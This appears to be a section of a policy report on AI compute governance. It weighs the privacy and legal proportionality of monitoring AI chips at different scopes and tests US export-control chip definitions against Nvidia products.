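Apple announced a system of this kind in August 2021. It would have compared photos being uploaded to Apple's online storage with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, and Apple's staff would have reviewed an account after about 30 matches. Within two weeks, outside programmers had extracted the matching software from Apple's devices and produced two different images with the same fingerprint. Apple postponed the plan in September and abandoned it in December 2022. In 2023 it told a child-safety group that scanning everyone's stored photos would create new weaknesses for data thieves to exploit,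 and that a tool for finding one kind of content could lead to mass surveillance for other kinds.

*Bugs in Our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) has fourteen authors, including Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, two of the founders of modern cryptography. Its main argument against scanning on the device is that a scanner on a phone can reach everything the phone holds, whereas a company that scans its own servers sees only what customers have chosen to upload. The phone's owner can't check what the scanner is looking for, and whoever controls the list of targets can add political leaflets to it without changing the software. Criminals can study the scanner on their own phones and learn to evade it, so it would work best against people who have no reason to hide.

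Much of this applies to workload monitoring on personal computers. A remote update could make software that recognises AI training also recognise encryption tools or file-sharing programs, without the owner knowing. The comparison is weaker in one respect, because an image scanner has to examine content, while a workload monitor might record only power or memory use. It hardly applies to a company's training cluster, which isn't a personal device. Abelson and colleagues object to moving scanning from servers to personal devices, and monitoring only frontier clusters doesn't do that, although it still has to protect the tenants whose data are on the servers.

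The European Union has come close to making scanning compulsory. In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a law that would let authorities order messaging services to detect child abuse material, even in encrypted messages. The European Parliament's position of November 2023 would allow such orders only against specific suspects or groups and would exempt end-to-end encrypted messages. After three years of argument, the member states agreed in November 2025 on a text without compulsory detection, which would let companies keep scanning voluntarily and have the Commission reconsider compulsion later. Parliament and the member states therefore both rejected general compulsory scanning going into negotiations on the final law. Preventing child abuse is about as strong a reason for monitoring as a government can offer, but it had not won agreement on scanning everyone's devices.

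### Chilling effects

People may change what they do because they think someone is watching, even if nobody looks at their records. Lawyers call this a chilling effect, and it is hard to measure because it consists of things people didn't do.

*Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (Penney, 2016) compares trends in views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013, when newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's documents about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Penney collected monthly page views from January 2012 to August 2014 for 48 articles on subjects such as al-Qaeda and car bombs. He chose the articles from a list of keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. Views had been rising before the revelations, then fell at once by roughly 20% to 30%, depending on the measure,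 and kept falling afterwards. Groups of less sensitive articles didn't show the same pattern.

The timing makes surveillance a plausible cause of the fall, but there are others. Interest in terrorism follows the news, and the Boston Marathon bombing took place in April 2013, two months before the revelations, so some of the fall may have been a return to normal. The page-view counts available at the time also left out visits to Wikipedia's mobile site, just as readers were moving to their phones. The comparison articles help account for the move to phones only if their readers switched at the same rate, and they don't help much with the effect of the bombing. Penney's data also can't show who stopped reading, or whether they looked for the same information somewhere else.

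The study is still reasonable evidence that publicity about surveillance can put people off lawful reading. It is probably more relevant to workload monitoring on home computers than to a registry of graphics cards, since the Snowden documents concerned what people read and wrote online. Someone who knew that their computer reported which kinds of program it ran might well hesitate to install an unusual one. Most people would have no reason to worry about a count of the chips in a company's data centre, unless they thought the monitoring also covered the messages and files they kept there.

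## What do tests of proportionality require?

European courts use a test called proportionality to decide whether a government may intrude on a right such as privacy. The usual version has four steps:

1. Legitimate aim. The measure must serve a purpose important enough to limit a right, such as public safety.
2. Suitability. It must help to achieve that purpose.
3. Necessity. No less intrusive measure would achieve it about as well.
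4. Fair balance. The benefit must justify the harm to the people whose rights it limits.

The necessity step is the hardest for supporters of broad monitoring to satisfy. They have to show that AI is dangerous, and also that monitoring only data centres would leave too much of the danger in place.

The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights applies to EU institutions, and to member states when they carry out EU law. Under Article 52(1), any limit on a Charter right must have a basis in law, be necessary, and genuinely serve the public interest or protect other people's rights. It must also respect the "essence" of the right, so some intrusions are unlawful however good the reason for them. The European Convention on Human Rights, a separate treaty with 46 member states, protects private life, the home and correspondence in Article 8. A government may interfere with these only if the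 law provides for it and it is "necessary in a democratic society" for a listed aim such as national security, public safety or preventing crime.

No court seems to have ruled on monitoring hardware to control AI, so existing rulings apply only by analogy. The closest European rulings concern laws that made companies keep everyone's phone and internet records in case the police later needed them.

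### Keeping records on everyone

A 2006 EU directive required phone and internet companies to keep traffic and location data for six months to two years. The records showed who had contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. An Irish civil-liberties group, the Austrian province of Carinthia and more than 11,000 Austrians challenged the directive. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union (the EU court) declared it invalid.

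The directive passed the first two steps but failed on necessity. The judges accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim. The challengers argued that criminals could switch to services the directive didn't cover, but the judges held that this limited its effectiveness without making it unsuitable. On necessity, according to a summary by Just Security, an American law and policy journal, they objected that the directive covered "all persons and all means of electronic communication" without distinguishing between them. It didn't require any link between a person and a crime, and its rules on who could see the records were weak.

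By analogy, a hardware scheme would not be unlawful merely because some developers could evade it. But a location log of every personal computer would share the directive's defect of covering everyone without any reason to suspect them. A registry of data-centre chips is easier to defend, since it selects equipment for a reason connected with the danger and contains little about anyone's private life.

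Some countries kept their own retention laws after the EU court struck down the directive. The Swedish phone company Tele2 told its regulator the day after the ruling that it would stop keeping the data, and the regulator ordered it to continue. In Britain, the MP Tom Watson and others challenged a similar law. The court decided both cases together in *Tele2 Sverige AB v Post- och telestyrelsen* (2016) and ruled that national laws may not require general retention either. Its press release, *The Members States may not impose a general obligation to retain data* (2016), explains that countries may still require targeted retention to fight serious crime, provided they limit the types of data, the people and the length of time to what is strictly necessary. They may target a geographical area if objective evidence points to a high risk there. Except in emergencies, a court or independent body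 must approve access to the records beforehand.

A compute threshold is a form of targeting that applies to machines instead of people. The *Tele2* reasoning suggests that regulators should base the threshold on evidence about how large a cluster someone needs to train a dangerous model. A regulator who set a low threshold only as a precaution would find it harder to defend in court.

### Exceptions to the ban on general retention

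In its 2020 La Quadrature du Net ruling on French and Belgian laws, the EU court kept the ban on general retention but allowed exceptions. A government facing a serious threat to national security that is "genuine and present or foreseeable" may order companies to keep everyone's traffic and location data for a limited, renewable period, subject to independent review. Governments may also require companies to keep all subscribers' names and, to fight serious crime, their IP addresses (the numbers that identify internet connections).

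The same case covered French software that searched everyone's traffic data for patterns suggesting terrorism. Such screening is probably the closest European analogy to workload monitoring on home computers. The judges allowed it only during a national security threat that would also justify general retention. They also required a person to re-examine any match before the authorities acted on it, because automated analysis makes mistakes. A permanent scheme for finding AI training would fit this exception badly, unless a government could keep showing that the threat was real.

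The EU court relaxed its rule on IP addresses in April 2024, in another case brought by La Quadrature du Net. A French agency was collecting the IP addresses of people who shared copyrighted files, then asking internet companies for their names. The court allowed general retention of IP addresses to fight any kind of crime, provided that companies stored them strictly apart from other data, so that nobody could combine the records to draw detailed conclusions about a person's life. It also let the agency obtain names without a court's prior approval in most cases.

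This helps the case for a registry of graphics cards, because it suggests that a list covering millions of people can be lawful if it reveals little and its holder can't link it to anything more revealing. The European Court of Human Rights reached a similar result in *Breyer v. Germany* (2020). German law required phone companies to record the name, address and date of birth of everyone who bought a SIM card, even a prepaid one. The court found no violation, partly because the records didn't include calls or movements.

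A shop that recorded who bought each graphics card would collect about the same information as a phone company that records who holds each number. But the police often need to identify the holder of a phone number, and it is much less clear what an AI regulator would do with the names of people who buy graphics cards to play games. A rule requiring shops to keep these records might fail a proportionality test because it isn't useful enough, even though the intrusion is small.

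The European Court of Human Rights is less strict than the EU court about mass collection. *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden* concerned a Swedish intelligence agency that intercepted foreign communications in bulk. The court accepted that a country could do this with strong enough safeguards, though in 2021 its Grand Chamber found Sweden's inadequate. A government defending broad hardware monitoring would rely on this case more than on *Digital Rights Ireland*.

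Charleton, a judge of Ireland's Supreme Court writing in a personal capacity, argues in *EU Data Nullification* that the EU court has protected "excessively abstract rights" to privacy at the expense of more concrete ones. He has a point about criminal investigations, because nobody can know before a murder whose phone records will matter. The objection carries less weight for frontier training, which is easier to target in advance because it needs so much equipment. EU governments haven't given up on data retention. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) describes an expert group's proposal for a common EU framework that would cover present and future "data handlers" of any kind.

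### Weakening security for everyone

The European Court of Human Rights considered compulsory decryption in *Podchasov v. Russia* (February 2024). Russian law required messaging services to store the content of all messages for six months, to keep records of who contacted whom for a year, and to help the security services decrypt messages. In 2017 one of these services, the FSB, ordered Telegram to help decrypt the messages of six phone numbers that the FSB linked to terrorism suspects. Telegram replied that it couldn't do this for its end-to-end encrypted chats without creating a weakness that would affect all its users. Anton Podchasov, a Telegram user, took the case to the court.

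Russia argued that nobody had shown that the authorities read Podchasov's messages. The judges held that storing them was an intrusion even if nobody read them. They accepted that fighting terrorism was a legitimate aim, but found the decryption duty disproportionate because it would weaken security for everyone in order to reach a few suspects. They also noted that investigators had other methods, such as examining seized phones. The security services had direct access to the stored messages and didn't have to show the company a court order, which made abuse easier.

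Russia had left the Convention in September 2022, so the ruling matters mainly for other countries. IRIS Merlin, a European database of media law, describes it as highly relevant for every country in the Convention. It also reports that two days after the ruling, the court found a violation in a Slovenian case about retained communications data.

A remote off-switch or reporting function in every personal computer would be similar to the weakened encryption at issue in *Podchasov*. If it created a weakness that attackers could exploit, it would put hundreds of millions of people at risk in order to control a few developers. But the comparison depends on whether the control can technically be limited to certain machines. In *Podchasov*, the judges accepted that Telegram couldn't weaken encryption for only six people, largely because Russia offered no evidence against that claim. A chip manufacturer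 can add a control to its data-centre products and not to its gaming cards, so a court might well treat a control only in data-centre chips differently. It would still need to consider the hospitals and other customers who rent those chips.

### The United States

American courts have no general proportionality test for surveillance. The Fourth Amendment to the Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, so judges ask whether the government has carried out a search and, if so, whether it was reasonable. A search for evidence of a crime usually requires a warrant from a judge.

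For decades, people had little protection for information they gave to a company. In 1976 the Supreme Court let investigators obtain a customer's bank records without a warrant because he had shared them with the bank. *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited this "third-party doctrine". Police had obtained a robbery suspect's location records from his phone company without a warrant. The Court held that obtaining seven days of such records was a search, because people take their phones almost everywhere and can hardly avoid carrying one.

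In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court went further. Police had no suspect in a 2019 armed robbery at a Virginia credit union, so they obtained a geofence warrant, which covers data on every phone near a place at a certain time. Google gave them anonymous location data for 19 users within 150 metres during one hour. The police narrowed these to nine, then three, and Google supplied the three names, including Okello Chatrie's. The government argued that two hours of data was too little to count as a search and that Chatrie had chosen to share it with Google.

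The Court rejected both arguments by six votes to three on 29 June 2026, although only five justices joined the main opinion. Justice Kagan wrote that the short period didn't help the government, because the police could pick any two hours from a record of everyone's movements. The Court left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid. In a separate opinion, Justice Jackson noted that the police had first asked for further data on all 19 users, and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor quoted in Jacobs's *The Supreme Court just ruled that police need a warrant*, thinks the ruling could support challenges to other kinds of mass surveillance.

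A log of where every laptop had been would give officials much the same power to look up anyone's past movements, so *Chatrie* suggests that they would usually need a warrant to consult it. The case offers less guidance on whether the government could require people's computers to create the log, because Google had collected its data for its own reasons. A company can also avoid holding such data. In July 2025 Google began storing location histories on users' own devices, and it told the Court that it could no longer answer geofence warrants for them.

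Cloud providers' billing records look more like the bank records in *United States v. Miller* (1976) than like phone location records, so American law would probably allow a know-your-customer rule for large amounts of compute. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result in *Chatrie* but not with its reasoning, wondered whether the Court was giving the third-party doctrine a "quiet burial". If so, even billing records might gain more protection.

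Two US rulings treat measurements of a home's heat or power use as searches. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court held that police carried out a search when they pointed a heat sensor at a house to look for lamps used to grow marijuana. In 2018, a federal appeals court upheld smart electricity meters in Naperville, Illinois, which recorded each home's consumption every 15 minutes. The court called this a search, but a reasonable one, because the city was managing its electricity supply and not looking for criminals. The judges warned that they might decide differently if the city took readings at shorter intervals, or if police could get them more easily. A regulator trying to detect AI training on home computers would probably want frequent readings, and would be looking for people breaking a rule.

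### Inspecting businesses

American law gives inspectors more freedom in businesses than in homes, but not unlimited access. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), hotel owners challenged a city rule that required them to show guest records to police on demand. An owner who refused could go to jail for up to six months. In a 5–4 decision, the Supreme Court struck down the rule because owners couldn't have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they faced punishment. The owners hadn't challenged the duty to keep the records, so it remained in force.

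The city had argued that hotels were a "closely regulated" business, a category that officials may inspect without a warrant. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Court set three conditions for such inspections:

- The government has a substantial interest in regulating the business.
- The regulation wouldn't work without surprise inspections.
- The law limits when, where and how inspectors may act, so that owners know what to expect.

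By 2015 the Court had recognised only four such industries: selling alcohol, dealing in guns, mining and running car scrapyards. It refused to add hotels, partly because running a hotel poses no clear and significant risk to the public. Supporters of AI regulation could argue that frontier training does pose such a risk. But data centres have no long history of close regulation, which the Court also considered. A legislature could avoid the dispute fairly easily by letting data-centre owners challenge an inspection before a judge.

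Homes have stronger but still limited protection. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), a San Francisco tenant refused to let a housing inspector in without a warrant. The Supreme Court agreed that the inspector needed one, but said that a judge could issue it based on conditions in the area, without evidence against that particular home. Congress could try the same approach for inspections of home computers, but courts would have to accept that entering homes to look for graphics cards is as reasonable as entering them to check for faulty wiring.

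### False alarms

The fairness of a monitoring scheme also depends on how often it accuses innocent people. This can be a serious problem even for an accurate detector if real violations are rare. With N machines, V of them breaking the rules, a false-alarm rate f and a detection rate d, one round of checks produces:

- false alarms = f × (N − V)
- true alarms = d × V

Suppose a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent machines and catches 99% of violations, and there are 100 violations in the world. If the detector checks 2 billion personal devices, it will produce about 2 million false alarms and 99 true ones, or roughly 20,000 false alarms for each true one. If it checks 10,000 large clusters and all the violations are among them, it will produce about 10 false alarms and 99 true ones. These numbers are all assumptions, and the figure of 10,000 clusters implies a threshold far below that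 of the lapsed American reporting rule.

The results change a good deal under other assumptions:

| Assumptions | False alarms | True alarms | False alarms for each true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion devices, 100 violations | 2 million | 99 | 20,000 |
| The same, with 100,000 violations | 2 million | 99,000 | 20 |
| 2 billion devices, 100 violations, false-alarm rate of one in a million | 2,000 | 99 | 20 |
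| 10,000 clusters, 100 violations | 10 | 99 | 0.1 |
| The same, with one violation | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 10,000 clusters, 100 violations, false-alarm rate of 5% | 495 | 99 | 5 |

At any given error rate, checking 2 billion devices produces about 200,000 times as many false alarms as checking 10,000 clusters, regardless of the number of violations, as long as they are rare. To produce only one false alarm for each true one, the broad system would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 20 million. The software described in Ansari's survey was wrong 5% of the time under cooperative conditions.

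The good result for clusters depends on which machines violators use and how often the detector runs. If violators mostly use scattered home computers, a system that checks only clusters will miss them, and most of its few alarms will be false. If the detector checked every cluster weekly and its errors were independent, it would wrongly flag about 5% of innocent clusters, or roughly 500, at least once a year. The same schedule would wrongly flag about 100 million personal devices.

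A second test could cut the 2 million false alarms to about 2,000 if it were as accurate as the first and its errors were unrelated. But an unusual program that caused a false alarm on one test might well cause one on the other. The second test would probably also require a closer examination of 2 million innocent people's computers. If an official spent half an hour on each, the work would take about 600 full-time staff a year. That cost might be bearable, but it is unclear whether a court would accept so many intrusions.

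A detector could also use a different standard for home computers, but there would be no reason to monitor them if it looked for megawatts of power use. It would never flag a laptop, even one running a small share of a training run spread over many homes.

European judges tolerate some false alarms. In 2022 the EU court upheld a law under which governments automatically screen airline passengers for links to terrorism and serious crime, though it interpreted the law narrowly and relied on the human review of matches. In 2018 and 2019, reviewers had found that at least five out of six people flagged by the software were false matches. That is at least five false alarms for each correct one, about the same ratio as in the last row of the table, where the detector wrongly flags 5% of innocent clusters. In the first row, for personal devices, the ratio is thousands of times worse.

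### Applying the test to the four scopes

All four scopes would probably pass the first step, because preventing serious harm from AI is a legitimate aim. Their results would differ at the later steps, and would also depend on what data the monitoring records.

Monitoring only frontier clusters is clearly suitable, since frontier training takes place there. A registry, location checks and identification of very large customers should also pass the tests of necessity and balance. Workload monitoring is harder to justify when a company's own reports would give the regulator enough information, so a government should explain why it can't rely on them. Inspections of cloud data centres would need rules to protect other customers. European law gives governments somewhat more freedom to intrude on business premises than on homes, though companies can still challenge an inspection.

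A registry of all data-centre AI chips is still fairly easy to defend, because someone could build a large cluster from many small purchases, and a regulator who recorded only the largest clusters might not notice. Workload monitoring is harder to defend, because much of this hardware has nothing to do with frontier AI. A university with eight chips can't train a frontier model on them, so a record that it owns them would usually be enough. Closer monitoring should begin only above a threshold.

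**All AI-capable processors.** A list of graphics card buyers might pass a proportionality test if a government could show that it was useful, because it reveals so little. Regular location checks would be harder to defend because of *Digital Rights Ireland* in Europe and *Chatrie* in America. Workload monitoring would be harder still, given the number of false alarms and what the readings would reveal about people at home. The case that monitoring is necessary would become stronger if developers learned to train frontier models across many home computers. Even then, a government would have to show that it couldn't detect this training in a less intrusive way, such as by investigating the organisers.

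A scheme that monitored all computing hardware would mostly cover devices that can contribute little or nothing to frontier AI, so including them would add almost no benefit. A court might still find the scheme suitable, since European judges don't demand much at that step, but it should fail on necessity because a scheme that left out phones and washing machines would work just as well. The final step weighs benefits against harms. People who believe that AI could kill everyone will accept much greater intrusions on privacy at that step, but their belief doesn't increase the benefit of monitoring devices that can't help train a frontier model.

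## Can the line be drawn around data-centre chips?

To monitor data-centre AI chips but not gaming cards, a government needs a definition that separates them. The definition could use a chip's computing speed, its memory bandwidth (how fast it reads and writes its memory), the speed of its connections to other chips, or the market its maker sells it to. It could instead use the size of the facility. The United States has tried all five, mostly in its export controls on AI chips. Those controls restrict sales and don't monitor owners, so they offer little evidence about privacy. They are still a good test of the definitions, because Nvidia stood to lose a very large Chinese market and had a strong incentive to look for gaps.

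### Connections between chips

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security introduced the first American controls on AI chips in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule meant to slow China's military modernisation. A chip needed a licence for export to China if it met two conditions. Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it was processing, had to be at least 4,800. It also had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. The A100, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2020, met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 and links of exactly 600 GB/s.

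The connection test barely affected gamers, because a game runs on one card, while the thousands of chips training a large model have to exchange results constantly. The RTX 4090, a top gaming card that Nvidia released the same month, has no special link to other cards and sends data through an ordinary slot in the computer at about 64 GB/s.

But the test was easy to evade. Nvidia slowed the links on its A100 and H100 to 400 GB/s and sold the slower-linked versions in China as the A800 and H800, which did AI arithmetic as fast as the originals. The Chinese company DeepSeek then trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. A connection test also misses data-centre chips that never had fast links, such as Nvidia's L40S.

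### Computing speed

A year later the bureau dropped the connection test. Export Compliance Daily quotes its explanation that chips below the old limits were still useful for training. The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), relied on two measures. The full definitions appear in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

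- Total processing performance (TPP) = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length
- Performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimetres

MacTOPS is the chip's peak speed in trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second. Chipmakers count each step as two operations, so the speed on the data sheet is normally 2 × MacTOPS. If a chip handles several number formats, the formula uses the one that gives the highest TPP. It excludes sparsity, a technique for skipping zeros that doubles the speeds in many of Nvidia's brochures.

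Nvidia advertises the H100 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second with sparsity. Without sparsity the figure is half that, 1,979, and multiplying by 8 gives a TPP of 15,832. Dividing by the die area of 814 square millimetres gives a density of 19.4. Nvidia advertises the RTX 4090 at 1,321 trillion, so the same calculation gives a TPP of 660.5 × 8 = 5,284. Its die measures about 608 square millimetres, so its density is 8.7.

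The strictest category covers chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. The RTX 4090 exceeds the 4,800 limit by 10%, so the rule put a gaming card in the same category as the H100. About ten weeks later, Nvidia released the RTX 4090 D for China, which has 11% fewer processing cores than the RTX 4090 and a TPP of about 4,708.

The TPP formula also overstates gaming cards' performance in AI training. Training commonly multiplies 16-bit numbers but adds up the results with 32-bit precision, which halves the RTX 4090's speed but doesn't slow the H100. The H100's peak speed in this kind of work is six times the gaming card's, although its TPP is only three times as high.

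The bureau intended the density measure to prevent a different kind of evasion, in which companies buy a larger number of smaller data-centre chips with the same combined power (National Law Review, 2023). Small chips have a low TPP but can still have a high density. But ordinary gaming cards can too. The RTX 4070, a mid-range card, has a TPP of 1,864 and a density of 6.3, which would put it in the strictest category as well.

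### The maker's intended market

The bureau avoided this by exempting any chip that has a TPP below 4,800 and is not "designed or marketed for use in datacenters". Chips for other markets that reach 4,800, such as the RTX 4090, remain in the category but can qualify for a licence exception. To use the exception for China, the exporter must notify the bureau in advance. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, counts these cards among the added burdens on American firms.

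The exemption means that very similar chips can be treated differently. Nvidia's L4, a small data-centre card, uses the same chip design as the RTX 4070 and has nearly the same TPP and density. The L4 falls in the strictest category, while the RTX 4070 is exempt because Nvidia sells it to gamers.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another American think tank, recommends keeping this distinction for now. Its paper *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* argues that it is very hard to write a technical definition that chip designers can't get round, and that nobody seems to have proposed a good enough one. The A800 and the RTX 4090 D are strong evidence for this. IAPS still wants the bureau to find a technical replacement eventually, because labelling a card for gaming doesn't stop anyone from using it for AI, and it cites news reports of Chinese workshops refitting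 gaming cards for AI servers. In the meantime, it says the bureau should refuse exceptions for any future gaming card that is highly suitable for large AI workloads.

Nvidia's licence terms give the distinction only weak support. Since late 2017, the licence for its GeForce driver, the software that operates its gaming cards, has prohibited use in data centres except for blockchain processing. Nvidia had a commercial reason for this, since it earns far more from data-centre cards. A software licence is unlikely to deter a workshop that already refits cards without Nvidia's permission. IAPS suggests that makers also void the warranty and refuse support when they suspect that a customer in a country of concern is using gaming cards in a data centre. That would inconvenience a large operator but probably not stop it.

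IAPS makes a more promising suggestion, that chipmakers design their gaming and data-centre products to differ more, but it doesn't specify how. One option is to limit how many other chips each chip can communicate with at high speed, a measure CNAS describes for exported data-centre chips. A fixed limit on gaming cards would make them worse for large clusters, while barely affecting gamers and collecting no information about them.

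Experience with artificial limits is discouraging, however. In February 2021 Nvidia released a gaming card that deliberately slowed down when mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The next month Nvidia accidentally published a driver that removed the limit. A restriction built into the circuits would be harder to undo than one that depends partly on software.

Nvidia already has a financial incentive to keep gaming cards unattractive to companies. IAPS estimates that data-centre GPUs would be about three times as fast as consumer ones at training large models in 2025, and about five times as fast in 2035. It warns that the trend could reverse, especially if gaming cards became the only way for American chipmakers to sell into China's AI market.

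### Memory bandwidth

A speed test can miss chips that are well suited to running finished models, such as Nvidia's H20, the chip at the centre of the dispute over backdoors. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9. The less strict of the bureau's two categories starts at a TPP of 2,400, or at 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2, so the H20 falls just short either way. Yet its memory bandwidth is 4,000 GB/s, higher than the original H100's 3,350, and the speed at which a chip generates text often depends more on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic speed.

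Memory bandwidth doesn't cleanly separate gaming cards from data-centre chips either. The RTX 5090, a gaming card released in 2025, reaches 1,792 GB/s, more than the first version of the A100. Nvidia's L40S and L4, both designed for data centres, reach only 864 and 300 GB/s. A limit of 1,500 GB/s would therefore cover the gaming card and exclude the L40S and L4, while a limit of 3,000 GB/s would exclude the gaming card but also every A100.

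A better test is whether a chip contains high-bandwidth memory, the stacked kind that AI chips use. This would exclude current gaming cards, which use cheaper graphics memory. It would still miss the L4 and L40S, and designs such as Groq's that keep a model's data in memory on the processor itself.

### Workstations and desktop AI machines

Many professionals use workstations, which are neither gaming PCs nor data-centre servers. Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, a card with 96 gigabytes of memory, comes in a Workstation Edition for designers, engineers and AI developers and a Server Edition for data centres. Both editions contain the same kind of chip and, with a TPP of about 8,000, fall in the strictest category, but only the Workstation Edition can qualify for the exception.

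The DGX Spark is a small desktop computer that Nvidia sells specifically for AI work. It has 128 gigabytes of memory, enough to run fairly large models, and its TPP is about 2,000. It appears to be exempt because it is a desktop machine. Nvidia's larger DGX Station is also for office use, but it contains a Blackwell Ultra chip like those in the company's data-centre racks. Even at half the advertised speed, the chip's TPP would be 40,000.

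Laptops are getting closer to the threshold of 4,800 TPP. The laptop version of the RTX 5090 has a TPP of about 3,650, or three-quarters of the threshold. The revised rules of spring 2024 made clear that limits on chips for China also apply to laptops containing them, according to Money.ro's *Washingtonul a revizuit regulile menite să îngreuneze accesul Chinei la cipuri*.

The table applies the definitions to Nvidia's published specifications.

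| Product | Sold for | TPP | Density | Memory bandwidth, GB/s | Position under the chip definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Data centres | 15,832 | 19.4 | 3,350 | Strictest category |
| L40S | Data centres | 5,864 | 9.6 | 864 | Strictest category |
| H20 | Data centres in China | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4,000 | Just below both categories |
| L4 | Data centres | 1,940 | 6.6 | 300 | Strictest category |
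| RTX PRO 6000 Workstation | Professional desktops | 8,000 | 10.7 | 1,792 | Strictest category, exception possible |
| RTX 4090 | Games | 5,284 | 8.7 | 1,008 | Strictest category, exception possible |
| RTX 4090 D | Games in China | 4,708 | 7.7 | 1,008 | Exempt |
| DGX Spark | Desktop AI work | 2,000 | Not published | 273 | Apparently exempt |
| RTX 4070 | Games | 1,864 | 6.3 | 504 | Exempt |

No single limit on TPP, density or memory bandwidth separates the four data-centre products from all the others. Sorting by intended market does, but only because Nvidia has decided what to call each product.

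### The rules in late 2026

The United States last revised these controls in November 2026, through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The technical limits on chips stayed the same, according to a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The new rule mostly changes who needs a licence. It extends the requirement to shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American-owned companies, subject to reporting. It also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licences worldwide but was never enforced.

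Exports to China depend on two further limits. Since January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) has been willing to consider applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, if the exporter meets certain conditions. It named Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X has a TPP of 20,800, according to *BIS Reverses Course*, an article by the data-centre services company Introl. The government seems to have chosen the TPP limit to accommodate an existing chip, whereas chipmakers have often designed chips to fit just under existing limits.

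Chip manufacturers have a separate test because they may not know what their customers will do with the chips. A manufacturer must presume that an advanced processor is a data-centre AI chip unless it can show otherwise. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2025 text, one way was to show that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. Apple's M3 Pro, a laptop chip, has 37 billion, so a test based on transistor count alone would also cover ordinary laptops. An approved designer can clear such a chip with a data sheet. The November rule leaves other designers fewer ways to clear theirs.

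A government could also use these categories to decide which machines to monitor. As introduced, the Chip Security Act would have required location checks on exported products in the same categories, apparently including the RTX 4090.

### The size of the facility

The revoked Executive Order 14110 instead applied its reporting duty to clusters regardless of chip type. A cluster was covered if it was in a single data centre, had networking faster than 100 gigabits per second and could perform 10^20 operations per second. The order didn't specify a number format, so a regulator reviving it would have to choose between a threshold of roughly 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision and one of about 50,500 at 8-bit.

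Under either reading, the test is much safer for individuals than a limit on single chips. An H100 has only three times the TPP of an RTX 4090, so a per-chip limit has to fall within a narrow gap that the next generation of gaming cards may close. Reaching 10^20 operations per second at 16-bit precision would take about 300,000 RTX 4090s, which would draw around 135 megawatts. They would also all have to be in one data centre, with networking about a hundred times faster than a typical gigabit home network. Even if gaming cards became ten times as fast, a person with one card would be 30,000 times below the threshold. Nobody could cross it by accident, and the regulator wouldn't need to know what any household owned.

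Even the largest scientific machines could stay outside the rule. El Capitan, the American supercomputer that became the world's fastest in 2024, has about 44,500 chips and falls short of 10^20 operations per second even at 8-bit precision. The test would wrongly cover some large clusters unrelated to frontier AI, such as those that recommend videos or advertisements. Big companies own these clusters, so the burden would mostly be paperwork, provided the rule didn't expose the data of anyone renting space there.

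The order's main weakness was the phrase "single data centre", because a company could divide its chips between two nearby buildings. The November 2026 rule requires a licence for chips going to a foreign data centre that provides more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to companies based in China or certain other countries. Splitting a cluster doesn't lower this total if its parts still work together, because the total includes "linked data centers", which Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes as separate sites whose networks let them operate as a single pool.

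Twelve million TPP is about 750 H100s, which at 16-bit precision is less than a hundredth of the old order's threshold. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls it "notably low" and says the AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence. Reaching the limit would still take about 2,270 RTX 4090s, far more than any home has. If a government used it for general monitoring, though, it would be low enough to affect universities and medium-sized firms.

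The rule has another gap because it covers only products that the chip definitions already include, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A data centre with 2,600 RTX 4090 Ds would have more than 12 million TPP in total but would apparently count as having none. A facility test can avoid this by counting every processor in the building, whatever its maker calls it.

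### Combining the tests

The best option today is probably to decide which chips to register by the market their maker intended them for, and which owners to monitor more closely by the size of their facilities.

The registry could cover chips designed or marketed for data centres with a TPP of at least 1,600. This would include all four data-centre products in the table, even the H20, and leave out the other five. The registry would not need general limits on density or memory bandwidth, but these measures would help a regulator notice when a supposed gaming card was really an AI chip. The regulator would need the power to add such a product by name, and the maker would need a right of appeal. The registry should also include the DGX Station because it contains a data-centre chip, even though a few of its owners might be individuals.

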